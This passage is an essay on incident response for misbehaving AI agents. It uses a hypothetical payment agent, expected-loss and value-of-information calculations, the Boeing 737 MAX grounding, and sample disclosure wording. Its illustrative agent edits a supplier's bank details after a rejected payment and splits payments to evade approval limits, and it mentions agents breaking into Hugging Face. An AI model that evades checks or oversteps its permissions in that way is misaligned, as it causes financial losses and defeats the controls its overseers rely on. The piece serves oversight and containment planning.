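Suppose the furniture maker is a large company whose agent also handles refunds, wages and orders. The company has removed the agent's right to edit suppliers' bank details, but the agent still has similar rights in its other jobs. Suspending it everywhere would cost $40,000 a day in overtime and late orders. Letting it run would mean a 2% chance each day of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a day, so the company should suspend the agent.

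The 2% is a guess, but suspension is worthwhile at any daily chance of the loss above 0.8%, which is $40,000 / $5 million. Even a manager who is 99% sure that nothing will go wrong today should suspend the agent, whichever team is right about the cause.

### How much is it worth to know the cause?

The choice of repair does depend on the cause. For $50,000, the company can put approval limits on all the agent's payments. This will solve the problem if the finance team is right that the missing limit was the cause, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that it was. If the IT team is right, the agent will find ways around the limits, and the company expects to lose another $4 million. For $1 million, the company can rebuild its processes so that a person or a separate system confirms every change the agent makes, which works in either case.

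| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap repair now | $50,000 + 0.2 × $4 million | $850,000 |
| Thorough repair now | $1 million | $1,000,000 |
| Learn the cause, then choose | 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $1 million | $240,000 |

Knowing the cause would save the company an average of $850,000 − $240,000 = $610,000. Decision analysts call this saving the "value of information", which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. The University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* compares a source of perfect information to a clairvoyant. Suspending the agent costs $40,000 a day, so the furniture maker could afford to wait about 15 days for a perfect answer. Compared with buying the cheap repair at once, it would be $410,000 better off after a five-day inquiry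 but $190,000 worse off after a 20-day one.

Real investigations are less reliable. Suppose the IT team adds approval limits to a test copy of the system and watches whether the agent tries to get around them. Suppose also that this test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever explanation is true.

- The test blames the missing limit with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The company then buys the cheap repair. The 0.02 in that sum is the chance that the test has wrongly cleared the model, in which case the company loses the $4 million.
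- The test blames the model with a probability of 0.26. The model is then the real cause with a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, and the company buys the thorough repair.
- The expected cost is 0.74 × $50,000 + 0.02 × $4 million + 0.26 × $1 million = $377,000.

The test is therefore worth $850,000 − $377,000 = $473,000, or about 12 days of suspension.

These results depend heavily on the 80%, so the company should try other values.

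| Chance that the missing limit was the cause | Best repair without further evidence | Days of suspension worth paying for a perfect answer | Days worth paying for the 90% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Thorough ($1 million) | 12 | 7 |
| 76% | Thorough ($1 million) | 18 | 14 |
| 80% | Cheap ($850,000) | 15 | 12 |
| 90% | Cheap ($450,000) | 8 | 5 |
| 95% | Cheap ($250,000) | 4 | 1 |
| 99% | Cheap ($90,000) | 1 | 0 |

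The test is worth most when the company is about 76% sure that the missing limit was the cause, because the two repairs then have nearly the same expected cost and a little evidence can change the choice. At 99%, the test is worth nothing to this company. Even if the result pointed to the model, the company would still be about 92% sure that the missing limit was the cause, and would still choose the cheaper repair. Before running a test, investigators should ask which result would change what anybody does, including people outside the company, because other customers renting the same model may have more at stake.

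The calculation also assumes that the agent stays suspended throughout the investigation. The company may do better to install the cheap repair, switch the agent back on and keep testing. Suppose that under the wrong repair the original expected loss of $100,000 a day continues, so that the $4 million is 40 days of losses before anybody notices. With a 20% chance that the repair is wrong, resuming work costs $20,000 a day on average, half as much as the suspension. The company could then afford about 30 days of investigation instead of 15.

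So a 0.8% daily risk is enough for the company to suspend the agent. It should be at least 60% sure that the missing limit was the cause before it resumes work with the cheap repair in place, and about 76% sure before it relies on that repair permanently. The danger is that the company keeps a temporary repair because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American regulators relied on a temporary repair after a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found MCAS had caused the dive, apparently because of faulty data about the wing's angle to the airflow.

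On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover from such a dive, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA's head later wrote that the agency had by then decided that the permanent repair was to redesign MCAS. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the redesign might take about six weeks.

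On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if the MAX kept flying with only the warning to pilots, there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must at least issue a directive when the estimate exceeds 0.02 crashes, and it had already issued one. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which it now expected by July 2019.

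The prediction of 15 crashes assumes that nobody ever repairs MCAS, so it is not by itself an overwhelming case for grounding. The FAA expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean roughly one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would fly only about 260 aircraft-years in the eight months from December to July. On this rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 3%.

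The FAA's draft *TARAM Handbook*, which MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) dates to March 2025, uses similar reasoning to plan repairs. For larger airliners, analysts calculate how long a repair can take before the expected number of deaths reaches about three. The rough calculation for the MAX gives about five, so the FAA's choice was close by this standard.

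The FAA's estimate also assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The handbook's formula multiplies the expected number of malfunctions by the chance that one ends in disaster and by the deaths that would follow. So if one crew in ten had failed, the FAA's results should have been ten times as high, and the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in four.

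The evidence for such assumptions can be thin. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for another risk analysis he had asked several FAA pilots for the same kind of figure. Their answers varied enormously, and he settled on one in 100. Boeing had evidence about MCAS itself from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator. FAA guidance expects pilots to react within four seconds. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

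The crash record was another reason to doubt the FAA's estimate. One aircraft had already crashed when the fleet numbered about 240 and had been in service for under 18 months. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash by then was less than 4%. Under the draft handbook, analysts are supposed to check their estimates against past events in this way. The FAA could have replied that the Lion Air crew had not received the warning, but the case for continuing to fly would then have depended on how much a warning would help. The government's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

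In December 2019 the FAA's head told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. But he wrote in his answers that after the crash it knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. A realistic test of whether warned pilots could cope would have helped more than greater certainty about the cause. An AI company can often run the equivalent test quickly by rerunning the incident with the temporary repair in place.

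### What the regulators knew in March 2019

A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators disagreed for three days about whether to ground the rest.

| Date | Authority | Decision | What it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | FAA | Keep flying | A raw satellite track of the flight |
| By 12 March | China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others | Ground | No data that the FAA thought would justify grounding |
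| 12 March | FAA | Keep flying | The raw track and an engineer's unfinished risk estimate |
| 13 March | Canada | Ground | Satellite tracking of the flight |
| 13 March | FAA | Ground | A refined track and a part from the wreckage |

Some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the MAX while investigators worked, because the two crashes looked similar to them. MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that one engineer's draft analysis gave a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* dates this draft to 12 March. The FAA told FlightGlobal in 2019 that a risk analysis it completed that day supported the grounding. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), the inspector general later found that the engineer had never finished the draft and that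 managers had not reviewed it.

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA the tracks of both flights laid over each other. It also reported that a part found at the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, before it had data from the flight recorders. AOPA reported that the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told CNBC the tracks were close enough to justify a grounding while the agency found out whether the crashes were linked.

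That is a sound reason for containment, but the FAA could have acted on it two days earlier. It had been looking for evidence of a fault shared by the whole fleet when it only had to decide whether the risk justified a pause. On the engineer's figures, waiting from 10 to 13 March carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash, though none happened. The inspector general concluded that the wait fitted the FAA's usual processes but called those processes outdated (CNN, 2023). He also recommended that the agency document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday.

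The delay may also have had an ordinary technical cause. Quartz's *The global satellite network that convinced the FAA to ground Boeing’s 737* reports that the satellite company Aireon supplied its raw data on Monday, 11 March, but Elwell said the first version was very hard to interpret. Aviation Today (2019) reports that the FAA received a longer and more refined track on Wednesday. PaxEx.Aero (2019) found no sign that Aireon had supplied anything new since Monday, so the improvement may have come from processing the existing data. In an AI incident, people who can turn raw logs into a readable sequence may speed up a decision more than additional logs would.

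### When containment is expensive

The MAX was grounded for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Costs that large are a serious objection to the rule of acting first. If suspending the furniture maker's agent cost $150,000 a day, the company would lose more by suspending it than by letting it run.

It will usually have a third option, such as holding back only payments to new or recently changed accounts. Suppose this costs $5,000 a day and removes 90% of the risk, leaving an expected loss of $10,000 a day. The total of $15,000 is less than the cost of a full suspension in the original example. High costs are therefore a reason to look for narrower containment before accepting the risk. A hospital that relies on a model for urgent care may not have that option.

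The decision may also harm companies other than the one making it. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, it avoided further delay to its own research, but the danger extended to companies such as Hugging Face that knew nothing about the tests. A developer that leaves other people's losses out of *G* will demand too much certainty before it stops.

Containment is also less reversible than it looks, because somebody has to decide when it is safe to lift. When the furniture maker suspends the agent, it should also set the condition for reinstating it. It might require 50 reruns in which the agent leaves every rejected payment alone. Even then, the true rate of misbehaviour could plausibly be as high as about 6%, so the company might limit the agent to small payments at first.

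### Does silence invite rumour?

When investigators refuse to speculate about causes, other people do it instead. In its notice of 11 March 2019, the FAA acknowledged that outside reports were already comparing the two MAX crashes. A long silence can also harm companies that had nothing to do with an incident. Dubach recounts that on 30 July 2026, two weeks after first disclosing the break-in, Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's tests.

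This is a good reason to publish early, but not to name a cause early. A company can announce what happened, what it has stopped and whom it has ruled out. The legal deadlines described earlier require little more, and the narrower first inquiries that METR proposes would also supply basic facts. Clearing a company can take much less evidence than blaming one, because it may be easy to confirm that the company wasn't involved.

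Investigators can share a judgement before they are sure of it when other people need it to protect themselves. If the furniture maker suspects that the model works around checks in general, the model's other customers would want to know before the suspicion is confirmed. Victims did not need Anthropic's July claim about Claude's beliefs to protect themselves, because they could replace their passwords without it.

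ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) to deliver judgements in time for people to act on them and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. But its analysts often write for a few officials who can ask questions. A company addressing the public should be more cautious, because many readers will see only a headline.

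### How to state an uncertain conclusion

The intelligence standards give analysts a fixed scale for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, "probable" means the same as "likely", so Microsoft would have had to think its crash-dump theory at least 55% likely before calling it probable. The terms are still too broad for some decisions. "Likely" covers both 60% and 79%, but the furniture maker should buy the thorough repair at 60% and the cheap one at 79%. When the choice of repair depends on how likely a cause is, investigators should give a percentage as well as the term.

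Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Two investigators may both think there is an 80% chance that the missing limit caused the loss, one after reading a single log and the other after 40 reruns. The second investigator's judgement deserves more confidence, and another log is less likely to change it. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. According to National Intelligence University, American agencies in the early 2000s increasingly stated confidence levels without defining them, including in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

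The standards also require analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider plausible rival explanations, and identify what evidence would change their view. When a judgement changes, they must explain what new information or reasoning changed it.

Dubach suggests four labels for claims in an AI incident report. "Confirmed" means named evidence supports the claim, and "assessed" means a named source has interpreted the evidence. "Unknown" marks a question the investigation has not answered, and "corrected" marks a claim that a later, dated statement has changed. He also recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but the company found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Readers need both facts to judge how close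 the attack came to Hugging Face's users.

### Sample wording for three stages

The statements below apply these rules to the invoice case, with invented results. The furniture maker could publish the first one on the day it discovers the loss.

> The company has confirmed that on Tuesday its AI agent paid $48,000 to an account that does not belong to its timber supplier. The payment software first rejected the payment. Logs show that the agent's account then changed the supplier's bank details and tried again. The company has suspended the agent. It does not know why the agent changed the details, or whether the agent has changed others. Companies using similar agents should check whether theirs can edit bank details. The company will publish an update on Monday at noon, even if it has nothing new to report.

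This names the agent because the evidence supports doing so, but it leaves out the model's motives and the developer's responsibility. By day 30 the company has run its test, and the result goes against its original view.

> The company confirmed that, when it added an approval limit to a test copy of its system, the agent split a large payment to stay under the limit in 6 of 20 runs. It assesses that an approval limit alone would probably (about 70%) not have prevented the loss, because the agent tends to work around checks. It has moderate confidence in this judgement, since a single team ran the tests on a copy of the system. The main alternative is that the missing limit caused the loss and the agent behaves differently in the test copy. The company would favour that explanation if the agent stopped splitting payments in a more realistic copy. Before these tests, it thought the missing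 limit was the more likely cause.

The company does not have to be certain before it chooses a repair. With a 70% chance that the model would get around the limits, the cheap repair has an expected cost of $2.85 million, so the company should start on the thorough one. It still has no good reason to accuse the developer, because it has not established what the developer knew or promised.

The final report can name a cause and say what remains unsettled.

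> The probable cause is that the company let one agent both change suppliers' bank details and pay the new accounts. The missing approval limit contributed to the loss, and the agent's tendency to work around checks very likely (about 90%) did too. The company has high confidence in the judgement about the agent because the developer's engineers reproduced the behaviour in three other jobs, which strengthens the day 30 assessment. The first statement incorrectly described one changed record. The agent had changed two, but the company found the second before any money left. Nobody has established which part of the model's training produced the tendency to work around checks, and the company will revise this report if the developer's training experiments point to a different explanation. The company makes no finding about legal fault.
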